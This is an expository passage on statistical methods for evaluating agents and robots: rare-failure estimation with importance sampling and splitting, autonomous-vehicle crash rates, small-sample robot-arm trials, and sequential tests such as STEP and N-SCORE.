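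Energy use is a common case where excesses and savings offset each other. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated underwater vehicles with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit on average thruster power. Drawing 100 watts too much for one minute and 100 watts too little for the next uses the same energy as staying on budget for both, so counting the share of minutes above the limit would penalise harmless variation.

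Across three vehicles and four tasks, Wang and colleagues' method used 14% to 65% less power than training on the task alone. For one vehicle holding its position, mean power fell from 2,196 to 1,636 watts, with standard deviations between episodes of 245 and 343 watts. Wang and colleagues report running ten episodes per setting. If these figures come from ten episodes each, the difference is about four standard errors, so ten episodes are enough for this comparison. The success rates of 80% and 79% must come from a larger test, because ten episodes cannot produce 79%.

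Even here, the mean energy use across episodes is not always enough, because a vehicle that recharges between dives cannot use energy it saved on an earlier one. If one battery charge covers 100 short episodes, the variation largely averages out within the dive. But if each episode is a full dive, the operator needs to know how often the battery runs out, which depends on the upper tail of energy use.

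Some tasks have no separate episodes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that should use as little power as possible while keeping the average delay below a limit. The system runs without resets, so long-run averages describe its performance directly. Training with a limit on the discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average.

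In other tasks, harm depends on several timescales at once. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) consider three employees who work with toxic substances. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day and around 400 units in a month. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled employee receives 17.5 units a day on the most dangerous job, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 units over 30 days. The next most skilled employee would receive 28 units in a day on the same job, exceeding the daily threshold. An average over employees and months would show neither problem, so a test of such a schedule would have to record each person's daily and monthly doses.

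## A simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Abdin's policies lose roughly one mission in ten, so a few thousand test missions are enough to compare them. When failures are much rarer, a test as long as the agent's training can miss them.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, demonstrated this at DeepMind with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Each episode starts from a random standing pose and lasts at most 1,000 steps. If the humanoid's head drops below 70 cm, it has fallen and the episode ends. They trained five agents for just under 300,000 episodes each, then tested the most reliable saved policy they could find from each. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and the five ranged from once in 60,000 to once in 180,000.

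If an evaluator tests the median policy for 300,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no fall is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{110{,}000}\right)^{300{,}000} \approx e^{-2.73} \approx 6.5\% .$$

For the most reliable of the five policies, the chance is 19%. Few evaluators test for as long as they train, and a test of 10,000 episodes would miss every fall of the median policy 91% of the time. (An appendix to the paper overstates the problem slightly. It gives a chance of more than 50% of seeing no failure in twice the average number of episodes per failure, but the correct figure is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.)

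### Why rare rates are expensive to measure

An estimate of zero for the median policy would be off by only 0.0009 percentage points. That sounds accurate, but it would be useless for planning a deployment with a billion episodes, which would include about 9,000 falls. What matters here is the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the true rate $h$:

$$\frac{1}{h}\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-h}{nh}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nh}},$$

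where $nh$ is the expected number of failures in $n$ episodes. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, however rare they are. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, this takes 11 million episodes. Random testing took Uesato and colleagues about 77 hours per fall, so 100 falls would have taken more than ten months on the same set-up.

The figure of 110,000 is an estimate from 5 million random episodes, which would contain about 45 falls, so its relative standard error is about 15%.

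Uesato and colleagues set the easier goal of estimating the true rate to within a factor of three in 95% of tests. Random testing needed about 510,000 episodes for this, which contain 4.6 falls on average. The estimate is within a factor of three if there are between 2 and 13 falls. About 5% of tests of this length have one fall or none, and much shorter tests would miss the 95% goal because they would have so few falls more often.

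### Ranking 50 saved policies

Rare failures also make it hard to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues looked for the most reliable of 50 policies saved at regular intervals during a humanoid's training, excluding the early period when it fell often. After about 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so an evaluator could only have picked among those 36 at random.

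The 36 policies were not equally good. In a much longer test of 160,000 episodes per policy, only two of the 50 policies never fell, so at least 34 of the 36 that had not fallen in the shorter test eventually did. The longer test took 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time.

Choosing the last policy would not have solved the problem, because reliability did not improve steadily during training. Uesato and colleagues suggest that such falls are rare during training, so training does little to prevent them. The average return usually improves more or less steadily, so a training curve would not have shown which policies were the most reliable.

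### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Whether the humanoid falls depends on its starting pose, which the evaluator can choose, and on any randomness during the episode. Let $f_*(x)$ be the probability that the humanoid falls when it starts from pose $x$. An evaluator who knew $f_*$ could run more episodes from dangerous poses, but learning $f_*$ from the fully trained agent isn't practical, because it falls only about three times in 300,000 episodes.

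Weaker versions of the agent fell much more often, and training had already recorded their falls. Uesato and colleagues used these records as follows:

1. They took the log of the last 200,000 training episodes. For each episode, it contained the starting pose, whether the humanoid fell, how far training had progressed and how much exploration noise the policy had used.
2. They trained a neural network on this log to predict the chance of a fall, $f(x)$, from any starting pose.
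3. To pick a test case, they drew a random pose as in an ordinary test and accepted it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. If they rejected it, they drew another.
4. They ran the frozen policy from the accepted pose and recorded whether it fell.
5. They gave each fall a weight that corrects for how much more often the test used that kind of pose.

Rejecting a pose costs almost nothing, because the network can score it without running the simulator.

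This is a form of importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. If the ordinary test draws pose $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the guided test draws it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i H_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $H_i$ is 1 if the humanoid falls and 0 otherwise. On average, each term equals

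$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f_*(x) = h .$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the network predicts poorly, as long as every pose that can lead to a fall has some chance of being selected. Poor predictions increase the variance.

### Why the square root

The variance of one term is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)} - h^2 ,$$

because $H_i^2 = H_i$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is never smaller than $\big(\sum_x P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}\big)^2$, and it reaches this minimum when $q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. If the humanoid falls 100 times as often from one pose as from another equally common one, the best test uses the dangerous pose ten times as often.

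Sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{f_*}$ works better than sampling in proportion to $f_*$ because the uncertainty that a pose contributes grows more slowly than its probability of failure. A yes-or-no result with a small probability $f$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt f$. If the starting pose fully determined the outcome, $f_*$ would always be 0 or 1, and the square root would make no difference.

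With this rule, the weight is $W = m/\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $m$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over ordinary poses. Estimating $m$ requires running the network on many poses, but no test episodes. If the network overestimates the danger of every pose by the same factor, the error cancels out in $W$. This helps because a network that learned from weaker agents will usually overestimate how often the final agent falls.

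### A worked example

Suppose one starting pose in 1,000 is awkward. The agent falls from awkward poses 1% of the time and from ordinary poses once in 100 million episodes. Overall, it then falls almost exactly once in 100,000 episodes. A random test with 10,000 episodes would contain 0.1 falls on average, and about 90% of such tests would contain none.

If the predictions are right, the square roots are 0.1 and 0.0001, so the guided test accepts one awkward pose in 10 and one ordinary pose in 10,000. Since ordinary poses are 999 times as common, about half of the accepted poses are awkward. The average $m$ is about 0.0002, which gives awkward poses a weight of 0.002 and ordinary poses a weight of 2.

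Of 10,000 guided episodes, about 5,000 start from awkward poses, and about 50 of these end in a fall. The estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000, as it should be. With 50 falls, the count of awkward falls has a relative error of about 14%. A random test would need about 5 million episodes to be as precise.

### How much the method saved

Uesato and colleagues used the same network to find a first failure. They drew 10,000 random poses, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted danger, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. They also tested both methods on a car in the racing game TORCS, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a wall.

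| Task | Random test | Guided test |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fall, Humanoid | 110,000 episodes (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Find one collision, Driving | 1,000 episodes (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three, Humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three, Driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 |

The search figures are the median and range over five agents. The guided search reduced running time by a smaller factor than it reduced episodes, because training the network took 70 minutes for Humanoid. Including that training, the guided search took a little over an hour instead of 77 hours.

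The gain for estimation is still large, but much smaller than for search, because an estimate has to include all the common ways of failing, while a search can stop after finding the easiest one. The guided estimator also ranked the 50 saved policies better than random testing did. It quickly found falls in the weak policies and selected one more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

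### Do strong agents fail like weak ones?

The method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to earlier agents' failures. Uesato and colleagues give a simple example in which the probability of failure is a product, $f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,k(\theta)$, where $g$ describes how difficult the starting condition is and $k$ describes how fallible the agent is. If a weak agent fails 1,000 times as often as a strong one, the network can learn $g$ from the weak agent's records 1,000 times as fast. The true relationship won't be this simple, and if the strong agent fails only in new ways, the weak agent's records won't help.

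A simpler search method, which reruns the final policy from the exact starting poses that led to falls during training, gives some evidence about how closely the failures were related. On Humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, which is fewer than 110,000 but far more than 33. One of the five agents could handle every pose on the list, so the method switched to random search. The agents had therefore often learned to handle the particular poses that once made them fall, but similar poses remained dangerous. The network was useful because it could recognise those similar poses.

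The estimates provide further support. Uesato and colleagues compared them with a rate measured separately in 20 million random Humanoid episodes. If the guided test had badly undersampled some common kind of fall, the estimates would have varied widely, with most too low and a few far too high. However, getting within a factor of three is a lenient test, since an estimator that missed 60% of the falls would still pass. The guided estimator also did better than random testing under stricter and looser criteria, which makes a large gap in its coverage less likely.

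### When the predictor misses a danger

Suppose the assumption fails in the worked example because another 1 in every 1,000 poses is dangerous in a way that no earlier agent's falls revealed. The agent falls from these poses 5% of the time, but the network rates them as ordinary. The true rate is then six falls in 100,000 episodes.

A guided test with 10,000 episodes includes about five of these poses, which cause 0.25 falls on average. In 78% of such tests, none of them causes a fall, and the estimate is about one in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. The 50 or so falls from awkward poses make this estimate look precise. In most of the other tests, a single unexpected fall with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000, 3.5 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the correct rate over many tests, but an evaluator normally runs only one.

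More guided episodes would eventually reveal the problem. But the standard error does not reflect it until the first unexpected fall, because the standard error, like the Wald interval, depends on the spread of the observed results.

A more cautious calculation does not assume that the network's ratings are correct. About 5,000 of the guided episodes start from poses that the network rates as ordinary. If none of them ends in a fall, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 60 falls in 100,000 episodes for those poses. A random test with 10,000 episodes and no falls would give a limit of 30 in 100,000, so the guided test gives a looser limit than a random test of the same length. Its apparent precision depends on the assumption that the poses rated as ordinary are safe.

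The Humanoid predictor built by Uesato and colleagues looks up similar poses in the training log and gives a higher risk when a pose is unlike any of them, so unfamiliar poses appear in the test more often. They also suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random estimate if the random test produces several failures. Running both takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. This protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but in the example above, 10,000 random episodes would contain only 0.6 falls on average, so they would rarely produce enough failures to use the random estimate.

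Later work on driving shows that learned samplers do overlook some failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains a model to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at a junction. Crashes with vehicles from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model overlooked crashes with vehicles from other directions. The researchers then trained a separate model for each direction to fix this. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), an older adaptive technique called the cross-entropy method undersampled two groups of crashes and oversampled a rarer one. The researchers could see this only because they had a reference set of crashes from random simulation, which evaluators lack when failures are extremely rare.

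### Finding a failure is not estimating its rate

A search that finds a fall after 33 episodes gives only a lower limit on how often the humanoid falls in ordinary episodes. Picking the most dangerous of 10,000 random poses can make any particular kind of pose at most 10,000 times as common as in an ordinary test. If the policy falls in one of 33 such episodes on average, it must fall at least once in 330,000 ordinary episodes. The measured rate of one in 110,000 is three times this limit. The search gives no upper limit because it doesn't test the poses it rejects.

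Searches for failures have since worked on commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning system of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. With random noise, the truck had no collision in 2,000 runs. The researchers then tried two methods that learn which noise causes collisions:

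- Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find likely noise patterns that cause a crash. After training, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

The second method found more varied and more plausible failures, although the first looks about 30 times better. The first method's noise patterns were far less likely under the assumed noise model, and it tended to find variations of the same failure. Even among the second method's nine collisions, Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and they attribute the other five to the planner.

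Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash in this situation. The 2,000 random runs put an upper limit of about 0.15% on that rate under the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues chose the noise model to represent the most noise an acceptable sensor may produce, rather than fitting it to a real sensor, so a real truck could crash much less often. This hardly matters for debugging the planner, because the engineers mainly need examples to study.

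### Importance sampling during an episode

Uesato and colleagues changed only how an episode starts. For a car in traffic, the danger often comes from what other drivers do later. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, therefore change the random disturbances at every step, depending on the current state. The weight of an episode is then a product,

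$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $d$ is the normal probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ and $q$ is its probability in the test. Products like this can easily get out of control. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is almost 14,000, and one failure can dominate the whole estimate.

A large recent application, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), limits this problem by changing other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments. Its simulated town has traffic that behaves like human drivers, including their mistakes. At each step, the software identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test and makes only that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. If drivers make a manoeuvre once in 10,000 opportunities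 and the simulated vehicle makes it once in 10, any resulting crash gets a weight of 0.001.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers applied this to Autoware, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 laps of a test route, which took 936 hours of computing, gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 crashes per million miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high. The test also revealed unexpected faults, such as Autoware sometimes stopping permanently in one small roundabout after changing its path to avoid a merging vehicle. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

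The crash rate leaves out crashes caused by misperception, because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles instead of camera and sensor data. The method also uses a model of a human driver to judge which situations are dangerous, so a fault peculiar to Autoware gets extra testing only if a human driver would also be at risk there. Learning from weaker agents relies on the same kind of assumption.

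Because Autoware crashes so often, the estimate could have been checked with ordinary simulation. Observing 100 crashes, enough for a relative error of 10%, would take about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million for a system as safe as a human driver. Importance sampling is most valuable for a system that safe, but errors in the estimate would also be much harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues also ran a separate test of 14 driving skills. It deliberately includes many difficult cases, so its results are not meant as crash rates. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed the road away from a crossing, but this percentage depends on which cases the researchers included as well as on how well Autoware drives.

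### Weighted tests for language models

The strongest numerical results for very rare events come from small language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often random sampling from a model with a fixed prompt produces a specified kind of output. They adjust the model's weights until the output becomes common, sample text from the altered model, and reweight the results using both models' probabilities for each text. The altered model serves a similar purpose to the weaker humanoid, but the researchers create it deliberately.

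They tested more than 300 events with known reference probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where the references were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, with the training of the altered model included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to distinguish two models whose rates differ by a factor of five. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, so the results do not show that the method works for the long tasks that current agents perform.

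### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another approach breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For the humanoid, the steps could be the head dropping below a series of heights, ending at 70 cm. If the head has a 10% chance of reaching each level from the previous one, the probability of falling through five levels is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version with fixed levels, called splitting. The evaluator starts $M$ episodes and saves the full state of the simulator whenever one reaches the first level. The next $M$ episodes start from these saved states with new random events, and the evaluator again saves those that reach the next level. If $S_k$ of the $M$ episodes at stage $k$ succeed in reaching the next level, the estimate after $K$ stages is

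$$\hat h = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{S_k}{M} .$$

With 1,000 episodes at each of five stages, the relative variance is about $5 \times 0.9/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.045$, so the relative error is about 21%. A random test would need about 2.2 million episodes to match the precision of these 5,000 shorter ones. The calculation assumes that the episodes at each stage are independent, but many start from the same few saved states, so the true error is larger.

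Splitting an episode also requires some randomness after the saved state, because every copy will end the same way if the policy and simulator are both deterministic. A related method, subset simulation, can instead make small random changes to the starting conditions and keep those that still reach the current level. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that subset simulation typically needs about 100,000 samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, compared with 10 million for random sampling at a relative error of 10%.

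Both methods need a score that rises as failure approaches. Uesato and colleagues did not use subset simulation because their failure signal was only yes or no. Head height would be of little help as a score if the humanoid stands upright until it suddenly loses its balance. Wang and colleagues try to learn the score from examples of failures and normal cases. When they estimated how often an image classifier misreads slightly altered handwritten digits, their mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of a conventional version with a hand-made score. Learning the score requires initial examples of failures, which may be unavailable for a very reliable agent.

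Companies already use such methods for driving. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they used similar techniques in their own tests, but that scenarios with many variables were still a major difficulty.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars are the best-known case of this problem outside simulation. Uesato and colleagues consider a company for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million accident-free miles. To justify deployment, the company must show that its cars have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 million accident-free test miles if the cars are tested at random on roads. This is the main reason researchers want to use simulation and importance sampling.

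Some fleets have now driven distances of this size. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, up from 220.6 million at the end of March, according to its safety data page. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which works out to about 185 such crashes instead of an expected 1,026.

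With 185 crashes, the relative error of Waymo's own rate is only about 7%, so chance cannot explain an 82% reduction. A larger uncertainty is whether the human benchmark describes the same streets and conditions. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries, but that estimate is less precise because it depends on far fewer crashes, and there are even fewer deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has examined the crash records separately. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. This is 1.3 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 1.6. The rate is not directly comparable with Waymo's count of injury crashes, because a crash can be reportable without injuring anyone.

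Waymo could not have used these miles to decide whether to deploy its first driverless cars, since most of them came from the deployment itself. Waymo has also changed its driving system and vehicles over the years, so the total shows how safe the service has been on average, not how safe any one fixed policy is. A serious fault in the latest version could go unnoticed in that average for millions of miles.

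## Robot arms: deciding with about fifty physical trials

A laboratory robot arm runs one trial at a time, and someone usually has to put the objects back afterwards, whereas a driverless fleet adds millions of test miles while it carries passengers. Holiday Robotics explains in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) that each trial takes up robot time and an operator's attention, and that a failure can damage the robot or its surroundings. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) add that large policies are slow to compute their movements, and put the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting.

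Such small tests can miss differences that matter in use. If jobs succeed or fail independently, a robot with a 95% success rate completes 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time, while one with a 99% rate does so 82% of the time. Detecting this difference in success rate with 80% power takes about 280 trials of each policy.

### How many trials studies run

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers. Of the 89 that report tests on a real robot, 19 never give the number of trials, and 39 give a number per task or condition. Among those 39, the median is 15 trials and the most common number is 10.

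A 95% interval of 10 percentage points either side takes 93 trials in the worst case, which Abuelsamen rounds up to 100. An interval of 15 points either side takes 39 trials, and one of 5 points takes 381. With 15 trials, the median, the interval extends almost 23 points either side of a rate near 50%.

The survey cites an example in which two policies had 20 trials each and success rates 18 percentage points apart, which left a more than 10% chance that the policy with the lower rate was really the better one. The example comes from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), which reports a pancake-flipping test with similar numbers. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). With a uniform prior for each success rate, the second policy has an 11% chance of being the better one. With ten times as many trials and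 the same success rates, that chance would be negligible.

### Starting positions and judges

Trials can also mislead when the conditions differ between policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times each from the same five starting arrangements. Overall, the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of their trials. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so a policy tested more often from the easy arrangements would have looked much better.

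After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers retested the first policy from four of the five arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier trials from those arrangements, but now it failed in all 8. Chance is very unlikely to explain this drop. Because the arrangements were the same, the researchers could tell that something else in the room had changed. Comparing an old policy tested before the reorganisation with a new one tested after it would have been worthless.

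The person who scores the trials is another source of error. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the test and having someone else score the trials. The scorer should also not know which policy is running. This doesn't prevent mistakes, but it keeps the scorer from favouring the new method in doubtful cases.

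### The Toyota protocol

Toyota Research Institute applied this advice on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behavior model is a policy that learns many tasks from recorded demonstrations, in this case about 1,700 hours of them. The team then trained the model further on one task at a time (fine-tuning) and compared each fine-tuned policy with a policy of the same design trained only on that task.

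They ran 50 physical trials and 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The physical trials came in bundles:

1. The operator sets up one starting arrangement by lining up the live camera image with a picture of the target scene.
2. The software picks a random order for the policies and does not show it to the operator.
3. The operator runs each policy once, restores the arrangement after every run, and answers yes-or-no questions about what the robot did.
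4. When every policy has had its turn, the operator moves on to the next arrangement.

If the light changes during the day, it changes for all policies alike, and the random order prevents any one policy from always going first. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the physical trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those. This disagreement rate is small compared with the sampling error.

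The table shows how often the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than the single-task one. Changed conditions include new lighting, textures, objects or robot stations.

| Tasks | Measure | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, in the original training data | Success | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Simulated, in the original training data | Success | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
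| Physical, new and long | Success | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| Physical, new and long | Share of steps completed | 4 of 5 | not tested |
| Simulated, new and long | Success | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Simulated, new and long | Share of steps completed | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The fine-tuned policies were significantly better in every group when the team pooled the tasks within it, but the difference in individual tasks was often too small to detect. With 50 independent trials per policy and success rates near 50%, a comparison has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 28 percentage points. With 200 trials, that gap falls to about 14 points. The many non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that the policies perform equally well.

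Fine-tuning did not always help. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of trials and did significantly worse than the single-task policy. In 89 of the 200 trials, the robot never left its starting pose, which points to a specific fault that the success rate alone would not have shown.

The Toyota team found many of their effects only because they ran more trials than is usual in robotics. They warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". This fits the survey's figures, since a comparison with 15 trials per policy has 80% power only when the gap is about 50 percentage points or more.

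After finishing the physical tests, the team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Even this project lacked the resources to repeat the tests, so the team checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment. The corrected model performed about the same under normal conditions and better under changed ones, so the published results may slightly understate the benefit of broad training. The team did not measure how much results vary between training runs of the same method.

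### What matched starting positions save

When two policies start from the same arrangements, an evaluator can compare them pair by pair. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail do not show which policy is better, so only the disagreements count. Let $\delta$ be the true gap between the success rates and $d$ the share of pairs in which the policies disagree. For 80% power at the 5% level, Abuelsamen gives the number of pairs as

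$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2} .$$

To tell a 50% rate from a 70% rate, an evaluator needs 57 pairs of trials if the two policies' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. If matching has no effect, the outcomes differ in 50% of pairs, and the evaluator needs 96 pairs.

The 30% figure is an assumption, because papers rarely report how often policies disagree, and the rate is hard to guess in advance. In the shirt-folding test, the starting arrangement largely determined the result, so matching arrangements would save many trials. Matching would save few trials if a policy behaved differently each time from the same arrangement.

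### Stopping when the results look good

Checking the results during a series of physical trials, and stopping as soon as they are significant, makes false positives more likely. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after every 10 trials, up to 50, this practice will find a difference that doesn't exist about 14% of the time. With no limit on the number of trials, a false positive is practically certain eventually.

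Adding trials after a disappointing result has the same effect. If the evaluator tests after 50 trials and runs another 50 only when the first result is not significant, the rate of false findings rises from 5% to about 8%. An evaluator can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, since running more trials normally seems careful.

A sequential test allows repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one than a single test would. Budde and colleagues use a simple version that divides the error limit among planned checks. Snyder and colleagues designed a more efficient one, called STEP, for comparing two policies on success or failure. The evaluator first chooses an error limit, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. For every possible pair of success counts after each trial, STEP then specifies whether to stop and declare the new policy better, stop and declare the old one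 better, or continue.

Snyder and colleagues compute these instructions in advance so that the chance of a false finding over the whole test stays below the limit. This has to hold for every success rate the two policies might share, because the evaluator doesn't know the true one. They also have to decide how much of the error allowance to use early. Using more early ends easy comparisons sooner but leaves less for close ones. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a decision.

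STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The largest savings came in close comparisons, which need the most trials.

Stopping a test early can show which policy is better, but it gives a poor estimate of how much better. The test is most likely to stop when luck has exaggerated the difference, so the observed difference tends to be too large. An ordinary confidence interval is also invalid after an early stop. Abuelsamen recommends instead reporting a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

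### Scores for partial progress

A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that almost finishes a task from one that never moves. In the pancake test, a third policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. It usually failed to lift the pancake afterwards.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to scores for partial progress. Their test, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

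$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr].$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$ is the fraction of the stake to bet. The method may adjust $\xi_n$ using earlier trials but not the current one. The evaluator declares the new policy better once the stake reaches 20.

If the new policy is no better on average, the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to one in 20, no matter how often the evaluator checks. With $\xi_n = 0.5$, each trial in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails multiplies the stake by 1.5, so the evaluator can stop after eight such trials if the old policy never succeeds where the new one fails.

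The 5% is the chance of reporting an improvement when the new policy is no better, not the chance that a reported improvement is false, although the paper's theorem is worded as if it were the latter. If a laboratory tests many ideas and few of them work, far more than 5% of its reported improvements could be false.

Snyder and colleagues replayed the Toyota team's recorded trials to see when each test would have stopped. The figures are trials per policy for the five long physical tasks, each with a maximum of 50:

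| Task | Success or failure (STEP) | Partial progress (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|
| Set a breakfast table | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Cut an apple into slices | undecided | 29 |
| Clean up litter | undecided | 36 |
| Install a bike rotor | undecided | undecided |
| Total for both policies | 376 | 286 |

Without early stopping, the tests took 500 trials. Sequential testing would have saved 25% of them using success alone, and 43% using partial scores. In simulation, it reduced 2,000 trials to 1,280 using success alone, and to 598 using partial scores.

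Most of the gain comes from the scores and early stopping rather than from the choice of test. WSR, an older general-purpose test, would have needed only 260 physical trials on the same progress scores. N-SCORE did better in other comparisons, such as one of four policies where WSR could not distinguish between two of them after 641 trials. The replay used only one sequence of trials per task, and a different order could have led to earlier or later stops.

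Partial scores and success rates measure different things, and they can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always completes five of six steps and then fails, while another completes the whole task 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The first has higher average progress, 83% against 70%, but never finishes the task. Progress scores help a researcher tell whether a change in training helped, but someone choosing a robot for a kitchen still needs the success rate.

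### Adding cheap simulator runs

A simulator can supply thousands of extra trials, but its results may be wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. The Toyota team also found two tasks with higher success rates in reality than in simulation. For one of them, the simulator's time limit was probably too short. When the team cut off the real trials at the same limit, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's.

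Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of paired trials to correct the simulator. They run the policy on $n$ objects both in reality, with scores $Y_i$, and in simulation, with scores $f_i$. They also run it on $N$ further objects in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real average is

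$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

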